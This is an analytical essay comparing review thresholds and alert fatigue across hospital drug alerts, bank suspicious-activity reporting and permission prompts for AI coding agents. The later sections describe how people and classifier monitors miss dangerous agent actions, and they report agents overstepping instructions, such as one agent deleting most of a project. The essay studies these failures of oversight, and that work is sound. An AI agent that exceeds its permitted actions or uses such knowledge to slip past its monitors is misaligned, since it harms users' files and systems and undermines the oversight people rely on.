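In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore raised its threshold for drug interaction alerts so that only interactions rated severe would trigger one. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after the change. The share of orders that triggered any medication alert fell from 25.6 to 16.0 percent, while acceptance rose from 5.3 to 7.4 percent. One order could trigger several alerts, so the figures are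 clearest for orders that triggered only one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction alerts | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Interaction alerts accepted | 398 (2.1%) | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate-drug alerts accepted | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Allergy alerts accepted | 21.4% | 17.9% |

The acceptance rate might have risen from 2.1 to 3.9 percent only because the hospital removed alerts that staff rarely accepted. The earlier records don't separate severe alerts from intermediate ones, so they can't rule this out. Suppose there were 4,461 severe alerts both before and after the change. If staff already accepted 3.9 percent of them before the change, they accepted about 1.5 percent of the intermediate ones, and their response to severe alerts didn't change. If they accepted 2.1 percent of both kinds, the number of severe alerts they accepted rose from about 92 to 175, but the hospital lost about 306 accepted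 intermediate alerts, nearly four for each accepted severe alert it gained. The study didn't measure how many of the lost alerts had prevented harm, so it doesn't show whether the change was beneficial in that case.

The duplicate-drug and allergy alerts are a better test of whether fewer interruptions make people more attentive, because their thresholds didn't change. Acceptance stayed the same for duplicate-drug alerts and fell for allergy alerts. The comparison isn't perfect, because the earlier figures excluded any of these alerts that appeared together with an intermediate interaction alert. Still, it suggests that removing over a third of alerts did little to increase attention to the rest.

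Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own records software with a commercial system in 2015. The old software had interrupted doctors for a carefully chosen set of drug interactions, and the new one alerted them to many more. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) compared three months under each system in three intensive care units. Doctors overrode 73 percent of interaction alerts under the old system and 97 percent under the new one. The override counts imply that alerts rose from about 450 to 4,700, while accepted alerts rose only from about 120 to 140.

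Wong and colleagues also looked at three common drug combinations that triggered related alerts in both systems. The total number of these alerts rose from 180 in the old system to 979 in the new one, but the number accepted fell from 54 to 48. This pattern resembles the four-group example, but the new system's alerts may have covered a wider range of drugs and patients, and some of the 54 earlier acceptances may have been unnecessary.

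The new software also changed how alerts appeared, showing them all when the doctor was about to sign and letting the doctor override several at once. Timing can matter regardless of volume. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared while they were trying to do something else. A change in timing could explain why responses got so much worse in Boston but barely improved in Baltimore. It's also possible that clinicians who have learned to ignore alerts don't start paying attention again when the number falls, or that one order in six was still too many at Bayview.

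Wong and colleagues examined 43 cases in which doctors overrode a warning about a "contraindicated" combination and the patient received both drugs. They found no resulting injuries, but the sample was so small that the true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. The labels were also stricter than those in the old system, which would have blocked only 12 of the 73 overridden orders that carried this warning.

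Some alerts are safe to remove even if doctors pay no more attention to the rest. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), a hospital surveyed its doctors about 35 types of alert and removed two that it considered unimportant for safety. One was only a notice that a drug was powerful. If nobody needs to act on an alert, its marginal risk is close to zero, so removing it saves time and lets almost no additional errors through.

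Monitor alarms are harder to cut this way, because the same reading can be harmless or urgent depending on how long it lasts. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports that 87 percent of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. If the monitors waited 30 seconds before sounding, about 73,500 alarms would remain. Nurses would also hear the alarm for every real emergency 30 seconds later, which might matter little on a ward where they now take ten minutes to respond, but more on one where they come at once.

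## Suspicious transaction reports sent by banks

Banks must watch for money laundering, which means moving money to hide its criminal origin, and must report suspicious-looking transactions to a government agency. Each bank judges for itself how suspicious a transaction has to look, so the bank sets the threshold for the agency's reviews. When a bank reports too many transactions, much of the extra work falls on the agency, whereas a hospital that sets its alert threshold too low wastes its own doctors' time.

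The bank also has a reason to set the threshold low, because US authorities fine banks for failing to report transactions that turn out to be laundering, but not for reporting innocent ones. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when these fines are too high. Takáts (2011), the journal version, concludes that more reports can mean less information.

### How the model works

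The model follows a single transaction through five steps.

1. The transaction is either laundering, with probability α, or legitimate.
2. The bank decides whether to monitor it, at a cost of m. If it does, it sees a high or low signal, which is correct with probability δ.
3. A bank that has seen a signal decides whether to file a report, at a cost of c.
4. The agency sees only whether the bank filed a report. It then chooses I, the probability that its investigation will uncover the truth, at a cost of kI².
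5. If the agency proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank F.

Let B be the value of the harm that a successful prosecution prevents. If a transaction has probability q of being laundering, investigating it is worth q·I·B − k·I² on average. This is highest at I = qB/(2k), so the agency investigates harder when laundering is more likely.

Suppose 10 percent of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90 percent of the time. Monitoring and reporting cost $10 each, B is $2,000 and k is $1,000. With these values, the best I equals q. Of 1,000 transactions, 180 give a high signal, and 90 of those are laundering. The other 820 give a low signal, and 10 of those are laundering.

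If the bank reports only high-signal transactions, half of its reports are correct, and the agency has a 50 percent chance of uncovering the truth about each. An unreported transaction has a 1.2 percent chance of being laundering, and the agency investigates it with a 1.2 percent chance of success. The bank's risk of a fine for not reporting a low-signal transaction is therefore about 1 in 6,700. A report costs $10, so the bank starts reporting low-signal transactions too once the fine exceeds about $67,200.

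A fine can also be too low to give a bank a reason to monitor. A bank that doesn't monitor saves $10 on monitoring and an average of $1.80 on reports, but it is ten times as likely to be fined. Monitoring is worthwhile for the bank only if the fine is at least about $10,800.

| Per 1,000 transactions | Fine below $1,300 | Fine of $10,800 to $67,200 | Fine above $67,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank does | Doesn't monitor | Reports high signals | Reports everything |
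| Reports | 0 | 180 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports that are laundering | – | 50% | 10% |
| Laundering cases prosecuted, out of 100 | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| Harm prevented minus all costs | $10,000 | $33,300 | –$10,000 |

With no reports, the agency investigates every transaction a little and prosecutes 10 cases. Moderate fines raise this to 45 because the agency can use the reports to identify transactions that deserve attention. Very high fines bring it back to 10 because the bank reports every transaction, so the reports no longer help the agency choose which to investigate. This outcome is worse than having no fines, since the bank still pays for monitoring and reporting. Takáts calls the rise and fall in prosecutions the "Information Laffer curve", after the idea in economics that raising tax rates eventually lowers revenue.

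Between $1,300 and $10,800, the bank and the agency can't settle on fixed choices. If the bank monitors, the agency pays little attention to unreported transactions, so the bank has little reason to fear a fine and would rather stop monitoring. If the bank stops, the agency investigates those transactions more, and the fine becomes a threat again. The manager who kept adding and dropping group C was in a similar position.

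The bank in the model has only two signals to choose between, so its reports stop being informative all at once. If there were many degrees of suspicion, the bank would presumably lower its threshold gradually as fines rose, and its reports would gradually lose value.

### How dilution differs from fatigue

The agency in this model can read any number of reports, and for any given effort it uncovers laundering as often as before, whereas the reviewer in the four-group example became worse at recognising harm. The agency's catch rate for reported laundering still falls from 50 to 10 percent, because reports no longer help it much in deciding where to look.

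Prosecutions fall partly because the agency spends less. Its best response to uninformative reports is to cut its investigation spending from about $45,100 to $10,000. But even if it kept spending $45,100, spread evenly over 1,000 reports that all look alike, it would prosecute only about 21 cases instead of 45.

The two problems need different remedies. Reducing the number of reports or hiring more staff would help tired readers. In the model, extra investigators would let the agency look into more transactions, but they still couldn't tell which 180 had worried the bank. The agency would do better if each report stated how strong the bank's suspicion was, but Takáts assumes that a short report can't convey this. That assumption is less plausible for software that scores an AI agent's actions, because the software can easily show the reviewer the score.

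An agency could distinguish fatigue from dilution by fully investigating a random sample of reports at different workloads. If the problem were fatigue, investigators would miss more of the laundering in the sample when they were busy. If it were dilution, they would find just as much of it when busy, but in their ordinary work they would choose fewer of the right reports to pursue.

### Lower fines and a charge per report

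Takáts's simplest proposal is to reduce fines to the range in which banks monitor transactions but don't report all of them. Supervisors could also promise a period without fines to banks with a good reporting record.

Less obviously, fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm makes the agency investigate more transactions, including unreported ones, so the same fine becomes a bigger threat to the bank. If B rose by half in the example, the highest workable fine would drop from $67,200 to about $44,800. A $50,000 fine, which was workable before, would then make the bank report everything. Takáts therefore considers the higher fines that followed the USA Patriot Act of 2001 an understandable mistake.

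Another proposal is to charge banks for each report. Suppose the bank in the example, which reports only high signals, adds one report with a low signal. The agency can't tell it from the others, so it investigates the new report too much and the others slightly too little. The net value of its investigations falls by about $237, while the report costs the bank only $10. A charge of $237 would make the bank pay for making the other reports less informative. This cost is much like the term missing from the fixed-accuracy rule.

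In the example, this charge would also make it much easier to choose a suitable fine, because any fine between about $50,000 and $1.66 million would make the bank monitor and report only high signals. The charge would cost banks nearly $43,000 per 1,000 transactions. Takáts suggests returning the money to the industry, which would preserve the incentive as long as a bank's refund didn't depend on how many reports it filed.

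Sometimes no fine can get the bank to monitor and report selectively unless the bank is also charged for each report. If better software cut the cost of a report to $1, the bank would report everything at any fine above about $6,700, but it wouldn't monitor and report selectively unless the fine was at least $9,300. With a charge of just $1 per report, fines between about $9,400 and $13,400 would work. Takáts expects technology to make reporting cheaper and suggests that charges may have to rise in response.

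A charge would deter some good reports as well as bad ones if the fine were too low to offset it. A bank that already wanted to protect a profitable customer would have another reason not to report them.

### Fines, reports and prosecutions in the United States

Takáts compares the model with US data from 1996 to 2004. The US introduced the current suspicious activity report in 1996. Fines and restitution for laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that receives the reports, imposed $0.1 million in fines for reporting failures in 2002 and $35 million in 2004.

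The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,400 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by 44,500 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering hardly changed. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious, to avoid trouble with regulators.

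This pattern fits the model, but it is only one country's history over a few years. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. The data also count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they may leave out drug trafficking convictions that a report helped to secure. The estimates of total laundering are rough, as Takáts admits, so fines may still have deterred some of it. FinCEN's complaint is better evidence that banks reported defensively than that defensive reporting led to fewer convictions.

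### Italian inspections and Italian bankers

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses Italian data on inspections in 2012 and 2013 to test whether this kind of pressure on banks mainly produces useless reports. It compares the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change over the same period at uninspected banks.

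Banks filed more reports after being inspected, especially if the inspection led to action, from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. Both high-quality and low-quality reports increased. Gara and colleagues conclude that oversight gave the authorities more information without reducing its quality.

This is good evidence that pressure does not always lead to worse reports, but it is compatible with the model, in which moderate pressure also adds information. Italian banks may not have reached the point where pressure does harm. An inspection can also make a bank monitor more carefully, which would improve its signals, whereas a higher fine for a bank that already monitors can only lower its threshold.

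The comparison would also largely miss any dilution that affected both groups, as would happen if extra reports from inspected banks made the agency pay less attention to every bank's reports. The four researchers worked at the Bank of Italy or its financial intelligence unit, which carried out the inspections, so they had some interest in a favourable result.

Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reach the less favourable conclusion that Italian bankers were likely to “cry wolf”, or file false reports, from 2009 to 2012. Italy had just replaced fixed reporting criteria with a “risk-based” approach, which relies more on the bank's own judgment. The change was meant to reduce false reports, but they probably became more common.

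They don't consider this a pure loss, because a lower threshold may deter laundering. A potential launderer in their model compares the risk of being reported when guilty with the risk when innocent. If S is the expected penalty after a report, the deterrent is

S × (share of launderers reported − share of innocent customers reported).

The deterrent is greatest at the threshold where a launderer and an innocent customer are equally likely to produce the evidence. When laundering is rare, that threshold produces many false reports. Suppose 1 percent of transactions are laundering and banks distinguish them from innocent transactions with a d′ of 2. At this threshold, banks report 84 percent of laundering transactions and 16 percent of innocent ones, so they misjudge about 159 transactions in 1,000. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation reduces the errors to about 28 in 1,000, but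 it also weakens the deterrent, because the gap between the two reporting rates falls from 68 to 48 percentage points.

Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues infer from the model, rather than observe, that banks missed less laundering after the change. They also assume that the agency judges every report correctly, so their results concern the banks' accuracy and can't show whether the extra reports made the agency worse at choosing its targets. The agency was under at least some strain, because it had a backlog of reports. It greatly reduced the backlog and changed its processing system in 2012, which is partly why the study's data end then.

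The two Italian studies don't necessarily conflict. False reports may have become more common across the country after the new rules, while inspections later led particular banks to file more good reports.

### Fewer reports in the Netherlands

In 2005, the Netherlands also moved to a risk-based approach. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) reports that the number of reports, excluding those from money transfer firms, fell from 50,631 that year to 25,093 in 2007. In the United States, reports from banks and similar institutions rose from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007.

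Dutch reports also seem to have been useful. In 2007 the Dutch agency judged 48 percent of the banks' reports to be truly suspicious. Convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. The largest Dutch fine for failing to report was €150,000, and the chance of any fine was close to zero. In the United States, by contrast, several banks had been fined $24 million or more. Unger and van Waarden consider the Dutch combination of low fines, few reports and many convictions consistent with Takáts's argument.

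Several facts weaken the case. The total number of reports, including those from money transfer firms, rose from 172,873 to 214,040, largely because two big firms, Western Union and MoneyGram, became subject to the reporting duty. There is no figure from before 2005 to compare with the 48 percent, so the evidence of improvement comes mainly from convictions. Some of the 2007 convictions must have begun with reports filed under the old rules, and laundering had been a separate offence in the Netherlands only since 2001, so convictions might have risen anyway.

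The Dutch agency could also sort its reports by comparing them with police files, tax records and social security data. It would notice, for example, that someone with a very low income had bought expensive jewellery. Such comparisons can restore information that banks have diluted, but they reduce privacy. The agency also knew which kind of business had sent each report, so it could set aside the 188,947 from money transfer firms when it looked at the 5,900 from banks. The growing total therefore need not have diluted the banks' reports.

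Unger and van Waarden doubt that the United States could easily copy the low fines. Heavy penalties and lawsuits are common throughout its legal system, and American businesses tend to protect themselves by following rules to excess. Dutch officials are more likely to advise and negotiate, and they developed the 2005 reporting criteria with trade associations. The fall in Dutch reports doesn't seem to have lasted. According to DNB, the Dutch central bank, the number of unusual transactions that banks report has since "risen sharply".

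### Reporting volumes and reforms in 2025 and 2026

In fiscal year 2025, US institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN. Banks and similar institutions filed 2.8 million of them, more than four times as many as in 2007. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties during the year.

How much dilution this causes depends on how investigators use the reports. In the model, the agency uses reports to decide whom to investigate. In practice, investigators often already have a suspect and search the reports for that person's name. An extra report about someone else does little harm to such a search, but dilution is a greater danger when investigators rely on reports to start a case. Of the investigations that the criminal division of the US tax agency opened in 2025, 89 percent had at least one bank filing linked to the main suspect,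 but only about 10 percent began with a suspicious activity report.

In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 people who search the filings, 90 percent said the data helped them identify new leads. People who find the filings useful may have been more likely to answer, and a useful search is little evidence of the value of the millions of reports it didn't return. The survey therefore can't show how many reports the government could do without.

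In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would let banks concentrate on higher-risk activity and spend less on low-risk customers. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that regulators would reserve significant enforcement for systemic or serious failures in running a compliance programme. The proposal would be less lenient towards banks that fail to set up an adequate programme. This is close to what Takáts recommends, since banks would have less to fear from a single missed report but would still have to monitor.

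The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). As described in these accounts, neither proposal includes a charge per report, and K2 Integrity, a consultancy, notes that FinCEN's proposal doesn't revise the requirements for suspicious activity reports. Any fall in the number of reports would therefore have to come from banks fearing penalties less.

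In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury might also raise longstanding reporting thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Banks must currently report every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not. Banks and other institutions filed 21.5 million of these reports in 2025.

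Raising a published dollar threshold differs from raising a risk score because launderers can respond to the published figure. Many already split large deposits into amounts just below $10,000, a practice mentioned in 1.25 million of the suspicious activity reports in 2025. A higher limit would let them move larger sums without a cash report, so the transactions that no longer required one might become riskier than they were when the Treasury chose the new limit.

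## Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents are AI agents that write software on a programmer's computer, where a bad command can delete a project or publish a password. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started with a very low review threshold. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it asked the programmer for permission before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), so programmers could not leave it to do a large task unattended.

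The programmer who answers the prompts usually also wants the task finished and usually suffers if the agent deletes something important. Unlike the agency that receives bank reports, the programmer can change the threshold by turning the prompts off.

### The catch rate for one dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automatic classifier would replace the user as Claude Code's default reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change. In the main experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

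The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent). The classifier, a language model that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's did not change with session length.

The testers would have added little to the classifier. They stopped 15 percent of the commands that it blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. Sorkin and Woods's model of alarms and operators allows for this kind of overlap.

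The classifier also seems to block very few harmless commands, which matters because a classifier could reach a high catch rate by blocking almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which it blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' ordinary work.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working in their own codebases. A bad command would have done them little harm, and they may have been less able to tell that it was out of place, so real users might do better than 13.6 percent. Real users might also do worse, because the testers knew they were being evaluated. These differences seem unlikely to close a gap of 75 percentage points, but they make 13.6 percent a poor estimate for any particular team.

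The decline from 17 to 5 percent is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the length of sessions or the position of the dangerous prompt. If testers had a fixed amount of time, those who clicked through quickly would have reached 50 prompts more often than those who read carefully, and the 5 percent would reflect haste rather than fatigue.

The experiment also didn't vary the base rate. Each tester saw one planted command, so someone who saw it after 60 prompts had probably just approved 60 harmless ones. Fatigue could explain the lower catch rate, but so could a growing expectation that every command is safe.

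Anthropic doesn't report the share of harmless prompts that testers rejected, which would help distinguish lower sensitivity from a higher criterion. If testers rejected 3 percent early in a session, the same share of all prompts that real users reject, their d′ would be about 0.9 at that point. If their criterion alone then rose until they caught 5 percent of dangerous commands, they would reject just 0.5 percent of harmless prompts. If they caught 5 percent of dangerous commands but still rejected 3 percent of harmless prompts, their d′ would have fallen to about 0.2, close to guessing.

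### Asking about 50 actions or 200

Suppose that the number of prompts did cause the decline, and that an agent takes 200 actions in a session that it could ask about. The user catches 17 percent of the harmful actions among the first 50 prompts and 5 percent among the other 150. If harm is equally likely at any point in the session, the average catch rate is

(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%)/200 = 8%.

If the agent asks only about the 50 riskiest actions, the catch rate stays at 17 percent. A dangerous command that would have been the 120th prompt might now be the 30th. If those 50 actions contain a share s of the harm, the user stops 17% × s of all the harm, which is more than 8 percent if s is above about 47 percent (8/17).

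The same calculation works for other numbers of prompts.

| Riskiest actions the agent asks about | Average catch rate | Share of harm they must contain to match asking about all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 47% |
| 100 | 11% | 73% |
| 150 | 9% | 89% |
| 200 | 8% | 100% |

Asking about 50 of the 200 actions is better than asking about all of them if those 50 are more than about 1.9 times as risky as the average action, and a risk model doesn't have to be very good to achieve that. With a model that met Meta's goal of finding 60 percent of incidents in the riskiest 10 percent of changes, asking about only 20 actions would stop 10.2 percent of the harm, which is still more than asking about all 200 would stop.

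If someone measured the catch rate in short sessions and applied the fixed-accuracy rule, they would expect prompting for every action to stop 17 percent of the harm, but it would stop only 8 percent.

The calculation fails if the 5 percent describes hasty users. They would be just as careless on the first prompt, so asking them about fewer actions would only remove chances to catch harm. But if people become more suspicious when a larger share of prompts is dangerous, as baggage screening experiments suggest, fewer prompts would help more than the table implies. Either way, the 50 prompts can't stop more than 17 percent of the harm unless the user also becomes better at judging them.

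### Approvals and harm in everyday use

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. The approval rate is weak evidence on its own, because most prompts are probably for harmless commands, which a perfect reviewer would also approve. The automatic reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can't get bored, yet OpenAI reports that it approves around 99 percent of the actions it examines.

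Claude Code can present a plan before it starts to change files. Users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts.

But plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval systems, ranks plans among the most informative things that agents ask people to approve, while the usual prompt for a single command shows only one line of code. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a user who doesn't approve a plan can choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change. Users might do this just because they prefer another design, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often people notice danger.

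Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier.

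These percentages depend on how readily the safety systems flag each kind of session. Suppose they flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 sessions with the classifier. Serious harm would then appear in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 with the classifier, reversing the result. Users also chose how to run their sessions, so the two groups may have done different work. Comparing harm per session also puts the classifier at a disadvantage, because its sessions can run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more opportunities to do harm.

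### Reviews of agent-written code

Programmers also review an agent's finished work when it submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project's code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues followed 400 people who reviewed agents' pull requests in public projects during 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews (11,429 in total), approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of the reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

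The code may simply have improved, since the agents received updates during the year. Yu and colleagues have no direct measure of its quality, but they give several reasons to suspect that reviewers became less careful:

- Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.
- The typical pull request didn't get smaller.
- A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did.

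None of these rules out the possibility that the agents' code improved. Agents could have improved while human programmers did not. A reviewer's experience is hard to separate from the date, because it grows over time and half of the reviewers contributed 17 reviews or fewer. As they gained experience, reviewers may also have learned to give agents better instructions, which would have improved the code they received.

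The drop in comments is ambiguous for a similar reason. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most, which Yu and colleagues consider more consistent with habituation than with justified trust. But good code leaves less to comment on, so better code would produce the same pattern even if reviewers read as closely as before.

The median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to longer queues, so a growing workload might have contributed to the change in approvals. Measuring the workload's effect on the catch rate would require knowing which approved changes contained faults.

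### Users who turn the prompts off

Programmers who are tired of permission prompts can turn them off. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program to run, which Anthropic considers nearly the same as allowing every command. About 62 percent of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

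Experienced users are more likely to let a coding agent act without approval. Anthropic research reproduced in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* found that they allowed this in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

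Interviews and surveys suggest that annoyance is a common reason for avoiding permission prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time and 20.6 percent said they approved requests by default. One interviewee, who sometimes bypassed the prompts, complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 agent users in a study chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

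In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, nearly half of respondents said they read requests carefully, and 76.6 percent said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than these answers suggest, but people may overestimate their own care, and the testers had less at stake.

Turning prompts off can be reasonable in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage. In the same survey, 82.2 percent said they were more likely to grant permission in such an environment. Some of the sessions without checks in Anthropic's data may have run in one.

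Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files or of flaws that could let them do so. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effects clear. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

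In one case, a user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. People rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected can't show how much turning off prompts raises the risk.

A lower threshold can therefore let more harm through even if the users who keep the prompts never tire. Suppose these users catch 17 percent of harmful actions, and the 50 riskiest of 200 actions contain 60 percent of the harm. Asking about those 50 stops 10.2 percent of the harm, while asking about all 200 stops 17 percent. But if the extra prompts lead more than 40 percent of users to turn off all prompts, the lower threshold stops less harm. A company that measured the catch rate only among the remaining users would still find 17 percent and might not notice the problem.

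### What reaches a person in auto mode

In auto mode, the classifier replaces the user as reviewer. Claude Code automatically allows most file reads, edits inside the project and commands covered by the user's narrow rules. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites. Auto mode has been the default for individual and small-team plans since August 2026, and in more recent versions it is also the default for new terminal sessions on all plans.

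The classifier works in two stages, like an alarm and an operator. In the earlier test, the first stage decided quickly and blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. The second stage used more reasoning to check only the actions that the first had blocked, and it cut the false blocks to 0.4 percent. It also let through some actions that the first stage had rightly blocked. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6 percent after the first stage to 17 percent after both.

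With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic selected some of these actions because employees had rejected them, so people do sometimes stop the kind of action the classifier misses. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually tries something else. The user can look through a list of recent blocks and approve one. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts asking the user again, and auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt. Users can also write "ask" rules so that particular commands always produce a prompt.

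Screening actions with a classifier before prompting the user greatly reduces review volume and should raise the base rate of harmful actions among those the user reviews. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 actions are harmful, and the classifier blocks 89 percent of those and 0.4 percent of the rest. It would block 89 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones, so about 18 percent of the blocked actions would be harmful, compared with 0.1 percent of all actions. Only some of these blocks would lead to a prompt.

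In auto mode, users can undo a correct block by approving the action, but they aren't asked about the 11 harmful actions that the classifier allowed unless an "ask" rule covers them. If all 89 blocked harmful actions went to people who approved them as readily as Anthropic's testers did, only about 12 would stay blocked. The safety of auto mode therefore depends partly on how well people judge the few prompts that remain, and on how often the agent finds a safe alternative without asking.

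Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. An "ask" rule for only those commands would keep prompts infrequent, which might avoid the decline seen in long sessions.

### Whether people judge rarer prompts better

Anthropic's August results don't include the catch rate for prompts that appear in auto mode. The closest available measurement is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

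One group of participants decided whether to approve each of the 18 actions. In another group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and left the remaining ten actions to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. This raised the share of overreaching actions among the prompts from 39 to 70 percent.

| | All 18 actions | 10 actions after screening |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 |
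| Overreaching actions among the prompts | 39% | 70% |
| Overreaching actions approved | 40.3% | 46.1% |

The people who saw fewer prompts approved slightly more of the overreaching actions. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement that a higher base rate might have brought.

The study is a weak test of whether fewer prompts reduce fatigue. Participants saw only 18 prompts, whereas Anthropic's testers did worst after 50, so the participants probably had little fatigue to reduce. The study took about 11 minutes, and the actions had no real consequences. In both groups, over 80 percent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but some may have welcomed the extra help.

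A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and received 10.9 prompts on average, about as many as the group with automatic screening, but they approved 66.8 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This difference is partly due to the rules, because people who chose "never" for a kind of action weren't asked about it, which left the decisions to people who were more open to it. But even counting automatic blocks, this group stopped only 40 percent of overreaching actions, compared with 60 percent in the group that decided on everything.

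Yan can't tell why people approved more actions after writing rules, but the result shows that approval rates can differ greatly even when the number of prompts is similar. To measure how rarer prompts affect programmers, a study could plant dangerous commands in the programmers' own projects, block those commands from running, and randomly vary both the number of prompts and the share that are dangerous.

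## Simulated reviewers who tire

Without such an experiment, researchers can assume a curve for how accuracy falls with workload and simulate the effects. Turan does this for reviews of an AI agent's actions, using a single review threshold.

Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, choosing mostly hard cases. Some look alarming but are harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages. Others hide a destructive command in encoded text. Fixed rules score the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scores the rest. A table then assigns a penalty to each decision.

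| Turan's label | Actions | Cost if the action goes ahead unseen | Cost if it goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 31 | 50 | 1 |

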